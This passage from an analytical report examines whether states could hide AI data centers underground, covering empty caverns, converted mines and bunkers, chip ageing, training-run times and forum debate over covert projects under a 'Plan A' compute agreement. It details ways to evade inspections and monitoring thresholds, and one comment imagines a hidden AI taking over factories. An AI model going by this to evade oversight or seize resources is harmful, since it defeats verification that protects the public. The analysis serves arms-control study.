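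Only a few states could rely on their own chip factories instead. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. It also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. A state that filled its hall with new Huawei chips on opening day would therefore be about as far behind as one that had stored Nvidia chips for most of the dig. But even 4% of Nvidia's output is a lot of chips, and a government could reserve some for itself unless the agreement also put Huawei's suppliers and factories under inspection.

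### An empty shell as an option

A government can dig before deciding whether to cheat on the agreement. An empty cavern is similar to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. The state pays for the excavation now and decides whether to buy the expensive computers when it knows whether the agreement is holding, whether chips are available and whether anyone has noticed the site.

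Digging first costs much less than building the whole site. Caverns and tunnels for 100 MW cost $34 million in the low case and $600 million in the high case, compared with $2 billion for the computers. The state can then open the site sooner once it decides to, because digging accounts for 15 of the 23 months of build time in the fast case and 38 of the 50 months in the slow case.

Digging early is worthwhile if

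p × V > K

where K is the cost of the shell, p is the probability that the state will later equip it, and V is the value of having the site running sooner. V is hard to put a number on. As a very rough guide, a commercial site worth $10 billion would gain about $0.7 billion from opening 15 months earlier and $1.7 billion from opening 38 months earlier, at 6% interest. With those values, the cheap and fast cavern pays for itself if there is at least a 5% chance that the state will use it. The expensive and slow one needs a chance of about 35%. A government that expects a race would put V far higher and might dig even if it thought cheating unlikely.

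This leaves out some costs. An unused cavern needs pumps, ventilation and guards. A bare cavern also saves less time if power is slow to arrive, and ordinary power and cooling equipment for 100 MW costs about $800 million. Buying that equipment early would make the option faster but much more expensive, and some of it might not suit the racks on sale by then. For a state that plans to cheat, the shell also loses most of its value if the state can't get chips to put in it. A government that takes the option seriously would therefore also want a stockpile of chips, which costs far more than the shell and becomes outdated.

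Digging an empty cavern would not break an agreement that restricts only chips and training runs. A state could therefore comply for years while shortening the time it would need to get an underground site running if it later left the agreement.

### Shells dug for another purpose

Digging first is cheapest when the state wants the cavern anyway. If the army needs a bunker, adding a hall costs only the extra digging, and the state can attribute the trucks and rubble to the bunker.

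China's new military complex near Beijing shows how hard it would be to judge such a case from outside. The *Financial Times* reported on it in 2025, citing US intelligence officials. According to NDTV's *China Building Military Facility 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon*, the site covers 1,500 acres about 30 km southwest of the capital. Construction began in mid-2024, and satellite images show deep holes. Global Construction Review cites a former US intelligence official who thinks the site's size and partly buried buildings suggest a wartime command center that would replace an older one in the Western Hills. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details.

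None of that evidence points to AI computing. Deep holes, guards and a ban on photography fit a command post, and a government would take the same precautions for many other purposes, so it would be a mistake to count the complex as a suspected data center.

Ruling one out would be just as hard. The example site's halls need about 20,000 square metres, a third of one percent of the complex's 1,500 acres. A satellite can measure the excavation but can't show what a particular hall is for, and the builders may not know yet. The difference would appear later, when the site needed 100 MW of electricity and matching cooling, far more than a command staff would use.

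Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a site it suspects. Even if a state let inspectors into its command bunker, they might find an empty hall that broke no rule, and they would then have to come back. A bare hall would take most of a year to line and equip, but one that already had power and cooling could be running a few months after the chips arrived, so an annual visit might miss the change.

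## How much time does converting an existing mine or bunker save?

A state with a disused mine or bunker could skip most of the digging, leaving mainly the lining, fit-out and commissioning, which take the last 8 to 12 months of the example site's build. If surveying and repairing the old space took another 3 to 12 months, the conversion would take 11 to 24 months, about as long as one chip generation. The repair time is an assumption, but the best-documented conversion, of a mine in Norway, took roughly two years from announcement to opening.

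### What the old space provides

A former mine usually has a portal, a road leading to it and tunnels wide enough for trucks. The mining company may also have left maps and records of where the roof was weak, which would shorten the ground investigation.

Much of the rock support is already there too, but miners often support a roof only for the few years they expect to work under it. Crews would have to knock down loose rock, add bolts and sprayed concrete, and drain or seal wet areas before installing computers.

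Many mines are too wet to convert. Euronews (2025) interviewed an expert about Intacture, a new data center in an Italian dolomite mine where the rock is completely dry. He had never heard of another data center in a mine, because mines are usually too humid.

Military sites often have blast doors and thick concrete walls, which reduce the cost of protection. They can also be badly polluted. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports that the new owner of a former nuclear missile base in Colorado found cyanide, lead paint, mercury, asbestos and loose cables that were still live.

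### Heat and power

Operators often present cool rock as an advantage, but rock absorbs very little heat once its surface has warmed up. The heat flowing into each square metre of wall is roughly

q = k × ΔT / √(π × α × t)

where k is the rock's conductivity, ΔT is the temperature difference between the air and the undisturbed rock, α is the rate at which heat spreads through the rock, and t is the time since the heating began. With typical values for rock and a difference of 20°C, the flow is about 5 watts per square metre after a year. Intacture has two tunnels, each 170 metres long, 12 metres wide and 7 metres high. Their floors, walls and ceilings could absorb around 60 kW, or 1% of the heat from the site's planned 6 MW.

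A converted site therefore needs either nearly as much cooling equipment as a new one or a large supply of cold water. The Norwegian mine, Lefdal, uses fjord water at 8°C. Its pumps would have to move a little over one cubic metre of seawater per second to remove 45 MW of heat if the water warmed by 10°C.

Old sites also have too little power. The Greek news site Sofokleous10 reported in April 2026 that the Colorado base ran on its own diesel generators, with enough fuel to supply about 2,000 homes for two weeks. That many average American homes draw about 2.4 MW, so the same fuel would run a 15 MW data center for a little over two days.

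The time a conversion takes is therefore

conversion time = max(R + F, P)

where R is the time for survey and repair, F is the time for lining, fit-out and commissioning, and P is the time needed to get power. A conversion leaves much less time than a new cavern for building the power supply. If the state had to wait four years for power, the average in the United States, converting a mine would take as long as building the example site from scratch.

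An existing grid connection can save as much time as an existing cavern. TeraWulf, an American data center company, is building above ground at a former coal plant with two 345 kV connections. According to Computer Weekly's *Datacentre dive*, the first steel went up in January 2026 and the first hall was due to start operating by July. Few mines have a connection that large, because drills and rock crushers need far less electricity than 100 MW of computers.

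A state could also generate the power on site. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a covert supply of that size may be possible. But a reactor generating 100 MW of electricity would also give off about 200 MW of waste heat, tripling the heat the site had to remove.

### Conversions with published dates

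Lefdal is a former olivine mine on Norway's west coast. Its customers include AI developers who train large language models, according to *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), a filing by 3i Group, the investment company that was taking control of the site. The owners announced the project in 2015, as Oladimeji (2026) reports for the data center directory Baxtel, and opened it on 10 May 2017. They had hoped to open sooner, with the first two tenants moving in during August 2016 and other customers following in October, according to MacSurfer's *The abandoned mine that's being transformed into a datacenter*.

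MacSurfer reports an initial cost of 250 million Norwegian kroner (€26 million). The owners said 45 MW was ready at the opening, which would make the cost only about €0.6 million per MW. Ordinary construction costs about $10 million per MW, so the €26 million can't have covered much of the equipment in the halls.

A company representative said in Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* that using the mine costs only 40 to 50% as much as building above ground. That seems too low for a complete data center. In Turner & Townsend's breakdown, the building and the mechanical equipment together make up 42% of construction costs, so even if the mine replaced the whole building and the fjord replaced all the cooling equipment, the owner would still pay the other 58%. The claim is more plausible if it covers only the halls.

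Intacture is partly a conversion and partly a new excavation. The company behind it was founded in September 2023 and had a working computer cluster 27 months later, in December 2025, according to *A European First from Italy's National Recovery Plan* (2026) by GPI, one of the project's shareholders. The mine provided access and a workforce used to the rock, but crews still removed 63,000 cubic metres to make new rooms. Excavation ended in 2024 and the equipment was installed in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intacture has opened a data centre beneath a mountain*.

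The Russian trade site ServerNews says construction started in October 2024. If digging also started then, crews would have removed all 63,000 cubic metres in three months, much faster than the large caverns were dug. More likely, the miners had already dug much of the space. Either way, installing the equipment took about a year, even though the site is much smaller than 100 MW.

The rooms at Intacture required about 10,500 cubic metres of excavation per MW, compared with 3,000 for the example site. Small sites probably require more excavation per MW because they still need shafts, tunnels and plant rooms. The €50 million investment comes to a little over €8 million per MW at the full capacity of 6 MW, about the same as ordinary construction.

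The Colorado missile base is the slowest conversion of the three. Nik Halik, an Australian investor, told *Business Insider* that he had bought it from the US government in 2021 for more than $10 million. In April 2026 he was still renovating it, at an estimated cost of $30 million. At $10 million per MW, that would pay for only about 3 MW even if he spent all of it on the data center, and he also wants a museum and a nightclub.

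This was one private owner with several plans and no deadline, so its pace is a poor guide to how fast a government could work. A government would still have to remove the same asbestos and mercury.

| Site | Start | Opening | Computing capacity | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | Announced 2015 | May 2017 | 10 MW in 2021, about 40 MW in 2026 | €26 million at first | Oladimeji; MacSurfer; UBS; 3i Group |
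| Intacture, Italy | Company founded September 2023 | Complete in December 2025 | 0.8 MW at first, 6 MW planned | €50 million | GPI; ServerNews |
| Missile base, Colorado | Bought 2021 | Not open by April 2026 | None yet | Over $10 million to buy, $30 million to renovate | Sofokleous10 |

Older conversions have worked on a small scale. Miller describes Pionen, a 1943 civil-defence bunker about 30 metres below Stockholm that the internet provider Bahnhof turned into a data center. Bahnhof is now converting a second wartime bunker, in Gothenburg. Mount10 converted two nuclear bunkers in Switzerland in 1996. A former Royal Air Force radar command post about 30 metres underground now houses cloud servers, according to Briefly's *Inside the Nuclear Bunkers, Mines, and Mountains Being Retrofitted as Data Centers*. But storing data and running websites takes much less power per rack than training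 AI, so these bunkers would need new power and cooling before they could hold many accelerators.

Many planned bunkers are never built. Survival Condo, a Kansas company that models its bunkers on old missile silos, said it had priced underground data centers at $45 million and $64 million, including living quarters for executives. The builders interviewed for *Corporations dig deeper* (Jones, 2025) cited no completed projects.

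In 2022, the data center developer Bitzero agreed to buy an abandoned missile-defense complex in North Dakota known as the Pyramid. The reported price was $250,000, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Bitzero to acquire former missile base in North Dakota*. That is about 0.05% of the $500 million expected investment cited by the Office of the Governor of North Dakota (2022).

For a state, too, conversion saves more time than money. Even in the high case, new caverns and tunnels make up only 13% of the example site's total cost, and repairs to the old space would offset some of the saving.

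### The first megawatts and full capacity

Operators tend to advertise the capacity a site could eventually reach. When Lefdal opened, DatacenterDynamics' *Lefdal Mine Datacenter officially opens* reported that it had 45 MW of power and cooling "available immediately" and the potential for more than 200 MW. A press release that Angela Guess quoted for the trade site Dataversity describes the 45 MW only as cooling capacity. One of the first customers, a German cloud company, planned to start with a single shipping container of servers.

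Lefdal filled up slowly. In 2021, the investment bank UBS put its installed capacity at 10 MW. By March 2026, the site had 37 MW in operation and 43 MW under construction, according to its new investor, 3i Infrastructure. After nine years, the site was still using only one of the mine's six levels.

Customer demand set that pace, because Lefdal rents out space and adds equipment when customers will pay for it. A government with its own chips could fill the halls much faster. But Lefdal's record shows only that a mine can be ready for its first computers within two years, not that anyone can install 100 MW in that time.

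The later expansion is a better guide to how a large conversion would proceed. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* describes transformers added in 30 MW modules and connected directly to the 132 kV grid. Lefdal put the transformers inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones, and had the last stretch of the grid connection reinforced to carry 200 MW. A state that added power in the same way could start computing with the first 30 MW and reach 100 MW with the fourth module.

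Intacture's advertised 6 MW is also a target. ServerNews, citing DatacenterDynamics, puts current capacity at 800 kW. The computer cluster can reach about 200 petaflops (200 million billion operations per second) when running trained AI models. That equals about 200 H100s at the H100's 16-bit speed, the comparison that gives the highest count.

One of Survival Condo's designs had four data center floors, only one of which would be ready at the start. A government that took over a site like this could run useful computations there soon afterward, but the time to full capacity matters more if it needs 100 MW for a large training run.

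### How many old sites would hold 100 MW?

Floor space sets a rough upper limit on the power a site can use. Lefdal's owners claim 120,000 square metres of computing space and a little over 200 MW, or about 1.7 kW per square metre. GlobeSt's *Titan I Launches Ultra Secure Data Center* (2001) reports that an American missile site offered almost the same density, 150 watts per square foot (about 1.6 kW per square metre). Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure about three times as high for an AI data center, 5 kW per square metre. At these densities, a 100 MW site would need between 20,000 and 62,000 square metres of rack space.

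The table applies the 2001 density and Koopmanschap and Barten's density to several kinds of site. The figures for bunkers and silos are based on the assumption that racks can use half the floor and that power, cooling and corridors take up the rest. The floor areas for ammunition caverns and underground factories are assumptions, because these sites vary so much. The conversion times are rough judgements based on the 11 to 24 months above, with more time for polluted or awkward sites. They apply only if power arrives in time.

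| Kind of site | Rack space | Possible capacity | Sites for 100 MW | Likely conversion time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single missile silo | 2,500 m² | 4–13 MW | 8–25 | 2–5 years | Stacked floors in a narrow shaft |
| Titan I missile base | 9,300 m² | 15–46 MW | 3–7 | 2–5 years | Pollution and scattered rooms |
| Large command bunker | 6,300 m² | 10–32 MW | 4–10 | 1–3 years | Thick internal walls |
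| Ammunition caverns | 5,000 m² (assumed) | 8–25 MW | 4–13 | 1–2 years | Small, separate chambers |
| Limestone mine | 31,000 m² | 50–150 MW | 1–2 | 1–2 years | Power and cooling water |
| Large hard-rock mine | 120,000 m² | 200–600 MW | 1 | 1–2 years | Power and cooling water |
| Underground factory | 25,000 m² (assumed) | 40–125 MW | 1–3 | 1–3 years | Very few exist |

The silo row uses the size of Survival Condo's bunker in Kansas, 54,000 square feet. Halik's base is a former Titan I missile complex with almost 18,600 square metres of floor space, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. The command bunker row uses a former missile-control building in Washington state, which is 136,000 square feet according to Mission Critical's *TiTAN Data Center Principal Construction Completed*. The limestone row uses the 330,000 square feet that the storage company Iron Mountain rents out as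 data center space in a former mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania. The whole mine is several times larger.

These capacities could easily be too high for the military sites. Halik's base has 17 chambers connected by 1,372 metres of tunnels, or about 80 metres per chamber. That is beyond the 50-metre reach of the usual optical cable, so many links between chambers would need more expensive equipment. A silo's vertical layout is also a problem, because every rack, pipe and transformer has to come down a shaft and fit on a round floor.

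Ammunition stores have small chambers with thick rock between them so that an explosion in one doesn't set off the others. Green Mountain, a competitor of Lefdal, started out in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger. Green Mountain now has more than 100 MW under construction in Norway, according to 3i Group's filing, but that figure doesn't show how much the old store could hold.

Mines have fewer problems with layout. The level of Lefdal that is in use has 14 side halls off a central avenue 300 metres long. The level can take 80 MW, an average of just under 6 MW per hall, which is enough for about 4,000 to 6,000 H100s. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* gives a limit of 100 kW per rack with water cooling, which is close to what Nvidia's 2024 racks draw but far below the 600 kW of the rack Nvidia announced for 2027. The owners could presumably raise that limit with bigger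 pipes and cables, since the halls have plenty of room.

An underground factory might be a good site to convert, because its builders will have planned for heavy machines, ventilation and a lot of electricity. A retired underground power station would be even better, because it would already have a grid connection and cooling water. But a state may not have one to spare.

### How many suitable sites are there?

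Pennsylvania has nearly 10,000 abandoned mines, but according to National Law Review's *How Pennsylvania Can Use Abandoned Mines for Data Center Hubs* (2026), nobody has built a data center inside or on top of any of the state's abandoned underground coal mines. Iron Mountain's data center is in a limestone mine. Limestone miners usually leave wide rooms with thick pillars between them, while coal mines often have weak roofs, water and flammable gas.

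An empty mine may still be suitable, because companies have less reason than governments to put up with a difficult one. But a 100 MW site needs dry, stable rock, wide halls, a large power supply and somewhere to send the heat. Few of the 10,000 mines are likely to have all of these.

The same requirements would help anyone looking for a hidden site. Inspectors couldn't visit every old mine in a large country, but they could start with the few that are big enough, dry enough, and close to water or power lines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the parties tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began. That search could include a survey of large mines and bunkers, although the survey would miss sites a state had never made public.

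Former military sites are often especially well known. Brookings' *Titan I Missile Complex Construction* reports eighteen Titan I complexes in five American states. The missiles were on alert only from 1962 to 1965 before newer ones replaced them, and the government later sold most of the bases. Halik posts videos of his renovation on YouTube. Commercial mines leave records too. 3i Group had to tell the Norwegian competition authority how much of Lefdal's capacity was reserved, online and under construction.

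However, known sites aren't always watched closely. Intacture lies inside a working mine, where trucks, rubble and new tunnels are normal, so a satellite image of the digging would have revealed little. Other governments may also know that a military tunnel exists without knowing how large it is or whether anyone still uses it.

### Conversion at 10, 100 and 1,000 MW

At 10 MW, or about 6,500 to 10,000 H100s, conversion largely overcomes the objection. Any of the larger kinds of site in the table would have enough room, and a state could bring in generators while crews repaired the halls. A clean, dry site could probably open within one to two years. Even if the chips were bought on the first day of the project, the newest chips at opening would do only 1.5 to 2.4 times as much computing per watt, compared with almost six times as much after the example site's four years.

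How much time conversion saves at 100 MW depends on whether the state has one good mine. A mine like Lefdal has enough space, and a government that could get power there within two years would save one to two years compared with digging new caverns. None of the converted sites described here has 100 MW running yet. Lefdal would have about 80 MW once its current construction is finished, nine or more years after it opened.

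A state without a large mine could divide the chips among several bunkers. If it used Titan I bases, it would need three to seven, each with its own repairs, power supply, cooling and staff. It could work on them all at once, so the build time might not increase much, but a long delay at one site would delay full capacity. The state would also have to connect the sites to use all the chips for a single training run. Each extra site adds people who know about the project and another place where someone might notice it.

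Old military sites are too small to hold 1,000 MW. All eighteen Titan I complexes together would hold roughly 270 to 830 MW, even if every one were available. A state would need two to five mines the size of Lefdal, or one much larger mine. Power would also be a serious problem, because 1,000 MW is almost a third of the 3,408 MW that 3i Group gives for all of Norway's data centers.

But a state that did have such mines would save the most time at this scale. Digging new caverns for 1,000 MW of dense racks would take 9 to 14 years at the pace of a single large site. In existing mines, the power plant would probably take the longest to build, at two to three years for a site that generates its own electricity. Even chips bought at the start would then be only one to three generations old when the site opened.

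## How much would an ageing hidden cluster still matter?

A hidden site with old chips could still train a forbidden model even if it fell behind the leading AI developers. The leaders themselves keep old chips in service. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), earlier generations were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, including the top seven, ran mainly on Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200. That list was probably out of date, because the newer Blackwell chips already supplied nearly twice as much computing power worldwide as Hopper.

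If the state bought its chips on the first day of digging, then by the time the example site opened, they would be about as old as the chips that leading developers move to other work. If the state instead converted a mine in one to two years, its chips would have another two or three years before reaching that age.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

The time a cluster needs for a training run is

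time = C / (N × s × u)

Here C is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips, s is the top speed of one chip, and u is utilization, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The example site would run about 70,000 H100s, which would perform 2.8 × 10^19 operations per second at an assumed utilization of 40%.

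The table compares this cluster with new chips that use the same power. It covers a threefold and a sixfold gap, the two ends of the range that would result from four years in storage.

| Operations in the run | 70,000 H100s | New chips, 3 times as fast | New chips, 6 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10 hours | 3 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 10^25 | 4.2 days | 1.4 days | 17 hours |
| 10^26 | 42 days | 14 days | 7 days |
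| 10^27 | 418 days | 139 days | 70 days |

Published proposals set their compute limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. At the lower end, old chips delay the state by a few hours, which is negligible after four years of digging. At 10^27 FLOP, they delay it by 9 to 11 months.

The 418-day estimate depends on how many H100s the site has and how many break down. The run would take 450 days with 65,000 H100s and about 290 with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, so 100 MW could power about 83,000, which would finish the run in about 350 days. With 70,000 chips, the run would take about a month longer if 10% broke down each year and the state had no spares.

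Lower precision would help more. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization when they estimate the cost of training on Nvidia's B200 chips. The H100 can also do 8-bit arithmetic, at twice its 16-bit speed, so the 10^27 run would take less than six months under those assumptions.

A state could break the strictest limit with less than 100 MW. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in six days and 10^25 in about two months, but would need 16 years to reach 10^27. The MIRI draft requires monitoring for clusters of more than 16 H100s, and a cluster of 16 would take five years to reach 10^24. A state gains less from newer chips or a larger cavern when the limit is lower.

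### What the state gets for breaking the limit

A state gains little from breaking a limit if the result is only a model it could have had anyway. Scher and colleagues list two models whose training already exceeded 10^24 operations: DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. The example site could match the computing behind either in about two days, but anyone can already download both.

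To gain an advantage, the state would have to train a better model than those already available. Running continuously for a year, the 70,000 H100s would perform about 8.7 × 10^26 operations, some 175 times as many as were used to train gpt-oss-120B. Nobody knows whether that would be enough training to produce dangerous abilities, and Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because the threshold is unknown.

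A developer also has to test its methods before a large run, and some tests fail. If experiments took up half of the site's time, the state would need more than two years to complete a final training run of 10^27 operations. New chips would cut this to between four and a half and nine months. A state that has to do its own research therefore loses more time to ageing chips than one that can use published methods.

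### If the agreement halts large training

The MIRI draft bans training runs of 10^24 operations or more and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The 10^24 limit is fixed unless the parties change it. Each year, a hidden cluster of old H100s could perform about 870 times as many operations as the largest lawful run. Its lead would be just as large in its fifth year if the chips kept working and lawful training methods didn't improve.

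The draft halts training but doesn't close the chip factories. New chips can go to monitored sites, where companies can run existing AI models on them. Lawful computing could therefore keep growing while the largest lawful training run stayed the same size. If the agreement collapsed, the other states could use their newer and far more numerous chips for training.

MIRI's group considered also decommissioning AI chips and their supply chain. They acknowledge that leaving chips in place would let a state break the agreement openly and move fast, and that decommissioning might lengthen the time this takes to a decade or more. They decided against it to preserve the use of existing AI. Decommissioning would also make a hidden cluster more valuable. The example site's 70,000 chips would be about 0.35% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, but if the parties destroyed most of the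 rest, the site could be the largest cluster in the world.

A long halt would still wear the cluster out, and the MIRI draft is meant to last for decades if necessary. At Titan's breakdown rate of about 3% a year, 74% of the chips would still work after ten years of use and 54% after twenty. At 10% a year, 35% would still work after ten years and 12% after twenty. The state could slow this by keeping some chips in storage, but it would then have fewer to use.

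### If lawful computing keeps growing

A different kind of agreement lets AI advance at a controlled pace. The best-known example is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. The nonprofit, which became known for an alarming AI forecast in 2025, released the scenario in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the proposal as slowing research so that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040. In the scenario, it would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

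*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a blogger who helped write parts of the plan, describes a scenario in which the United States and China take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move almost all of them into data centers that both sides can audit. The two countries then advance AI at the same rate under a shared, rising ceiling on its ability, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. They use those systems to work on making more powerful AI safe, and computing power keeps growing throughout.

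In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The project's compute is equal to 1/400 of the world total, or 1/200 of the half used for AI research.

The AI Futures Project gives a wider range for what China could divert. It estimates with 80% confidence that a competent effort, begun a year before the deal, would get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that American enforcement is also competent. Astral Codex Ten rounds the untraced share to 1.5%, which would be 3 million H100-equivalents in 2029, six times as many as in the covert branch.

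Hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029 would be a smaller step than it sounds today. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's present supply at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and 500,000 would be about 18% of that. Much of the supply is out of reach, because Chinese companies rent some of it from data centers abroad and can't move those machines underground. Smuggled chips would be easier to divert. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

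The age of the chips affects how many sites the project would need. Computing power equal to 500,000 H100s would draw about 700 MW if the project used H100s, which would require seven example sites. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, the same computing power would draw roughly 260 to 310 MW and require about three sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing even 100,000 H100-equivalents in one facility would be difficult, so a project of this size would probably need several sites either way.

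### Why the covert project takes so long

Astral Codex Ten reports that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. This surprised one reader, because the scenario puts developers only about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins. The AI Futures Project answered that computing power is a main driver of research, and the covert project would have very little.

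A simple formula shows how much depends on the strength of that link:

time = w × (L / H)^a

Here w is the number of years the work would take the leading developers, L is their research computing, H is the hidden project's computing, and a measures how strongly research speed depends on computing. If L is 100 million H100-equivalents and H is 500,000, L/H is 200. The table shows how long the hidden project would then take to do one year of the leading developers' research.

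| Value of a | Meaning | Time for 500,000 H100-equivalents | Time for 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed grows in proportion to computing | 200 years | 1,400 years |
| 0.5 | Speed grows with the square root | 14 years | 38 years |
| 0.3 | Speed grows weakly | 5 years | 9 years |

The square-root case gives an answer close to the scenario's, although this formula is far simpler than the AI Futures Project's model. In all three cases, the example site alone would be too small to catch up soon.

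A halt today would leave the hidden project with a smaller compute disadvantage. If half of the present 20 million H100-equivalents went to research, 500,000 hidden ones would need about four and a half years in the square-root case to do one year of leading work, and 70,000 would need 12 years. But the project would also start from less capable AI, so it would probably have more than one year of work to do.

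Neither comparison changes much if the hidden chips are a generation old. In the square-root case, chips twice as fast would cut the 14 years to 10. The hidden project's small size slows it far more than the age of its chips does.

### Would the cluster be worth having at all?

The scenario puts a covert project's chance of winning below 10%, according to a passage a reader quoted under an AI Futures Project post. The project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, so this estimate reflects the risk of discovery as well as the shortage of computing. The scenario concludes that the attempt wouldn't be worth making.

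The reader disagreed, arguing that China would benefit even if the project never won, because the deal would slow the United States. That is a good reason for China to sign but a weaker reason to build a hidden cluster, since China would get the slowdown without cheating. A government might still want the cluster as insurance in case the deal collapsed or the other side was also cheating.

In the forum discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project agreed that a hidden cluster could matter more under a long halt. He thought 100,000 hidden GPUs would give little advantage under Plan A. If the world had instead destroyed its chip factories, he could imagine a covert project that improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold over the 2030s and by 2040 was within a few years of automating AI research. He didn't consider the outcome obvious either way.

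The commenter who had proposed destroying the factories was less worried. He thought spies had an over 70% chance of finding a covert project, and he expected other governments to bomb it. He also argued that a hidden AI would need factories, robots and more chips before it could change the balance of power. Building those from nothing would be easy to see. But under Plan A they would already exist, and a cleverer hidden AI might find a way to take over some of them.

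These two arguments concern different stages of a hidden project. Abundant lawful computing makes it harder for the project to get ahead, because the other side can respond with hundreds of times more chips. If the project got ahead anyway, its AI would have more computing available to use. For a cluster the size of the example site, getting ahead is the larger obstacle.

The commenter also said that GPUs mostly break after about five years. Titan's GPUs lasted much better than that, but newer chips may do worse. A project that takes more than a decade needs its chips to last at least twice as long as he expects.

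Commenters also disagreed about whether a government would try at all. The same commenter doubted that the United States or China would, if both feared AI enough to accept such a deal. Another replied that fear would only lead them to agree on a lower ceiling, and each could still gain power by secretly exceeding it. The first commenter answered that countries sometimes keep commitments even when breaking them would benefit them. The AI Futures Project calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess, and its team members had differing intuitions.

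### What better methods do for old chips

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. The studies behind *GATE* imply a factor of 1.7 to 2.5. Over four years, the first estimate compounds to a factor of 81, and the second to a factor of about 8 to 39.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Operations needed after four years | Time on 70,000 H100s |
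|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 | 418 days |
| 1.7 times | 1.2 × 10^26 | 50 days |
| 2.5 times | 2.6 × 10^25 | 11 days |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 days |

The table starts with a model that needs 10^27 operations today. By the time the example site opened, even the slowest improvement in methods would save the state more time than chips six times as fast would save on their own. Better methods don't help in a race, where rivals have them too, but they help a great deal if the state only needs to reach a fixed level of ability.

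These averages may overstate what a small project can use. One commenter on the scenario estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, a method that saves a lot of computation in a run of 10^27 operations may save much less in a run of 10^25, and the shortest times in the table would be too optimistic.

Progress can also be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of ordinary progress at once. A similar discovery would shorten the 418-day run to 58 days, and other governments might have little warning.

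Better methods would also undermine the agreement's limits. If methods improve by a factor of three a year, the cluster size that inspectors need to monitor shrinks by the same factor. A threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two, and less than one after three. The MIRI draft would therefore ban research that makes frontier AI more capable. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes the ban easier to enforce. A hidden project would need to recruit some of them.

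Plan A deals with the same problem by making research public. The AI Futures Project expects companies to spend less on new methods if competitors can copy them immediately, so most progress would come from adding chips, which a covert project can't copy. However, the hidden team can also read the published methods.

Critics in the discussion doubted that publication would slow research much. One pointed out that researchers like to publish and may prefer companies that let them. He also said a member of the project had accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another commenter didn't think regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If they halved it, a threefold yearly gain would become about 1.7-fold, and the run in the table would take around 50 days instead of five.

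A third commenter wanted to restrict publication and have Chinese and American researchers watch each other's laboratories. The reply, which applies to hidden clusters generally, was that if both governments learned of a very efficient method this way, each could run it in secret on hardware the other didn't know about. Old chips would then be good enough, and even a small hidden site could be dangerous.

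### Running copies of an existing model

A state can also use a hidden cluster to run an already trained model. Limits on training operations don't apply to this use, although the MIRI draft would still forbid an unmonitored cluster of this size. The first step in monitoring under the draft is to check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones.

The number of copies of a model that a site can run depends mainly on memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model fits on two servers of eight chips with some room left for its working data. The example site could run about 4,400 such copies. If each copy worked on 50 tasks at once, which is an assumption, the site would handle almost 220,000 tasks at a time.

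Old chips are better suited to running a model than to training one, because how fast a model produces text often depends on memory bandwidth, and old chips are less far behind in bandwidth than in computing speed. The state would also not have to connect all 70,000 chips into one machine, since each copy of the model needs only two servers. If a server broke down, only the copy running on it would stop.

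The state would first need a model worth running. Under a halt, it could use any model it had downloaded or trained before the agreement. Under Plan A, the best models would run only in guarded data centers. Astral Codex Ten describes network links so slow that copying a model out would take decades. A hidden cluster could then run only older or publicly available models, unless someone inside a guarded data center helped.

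The state could also improve an old model by training it further, which usually takes far fewer operations than starting again. One critic of Plan A worried that published research would let people make freely available models dangerously capable in this way. Scher and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that get more out of running a model or adjusting it after its main training.

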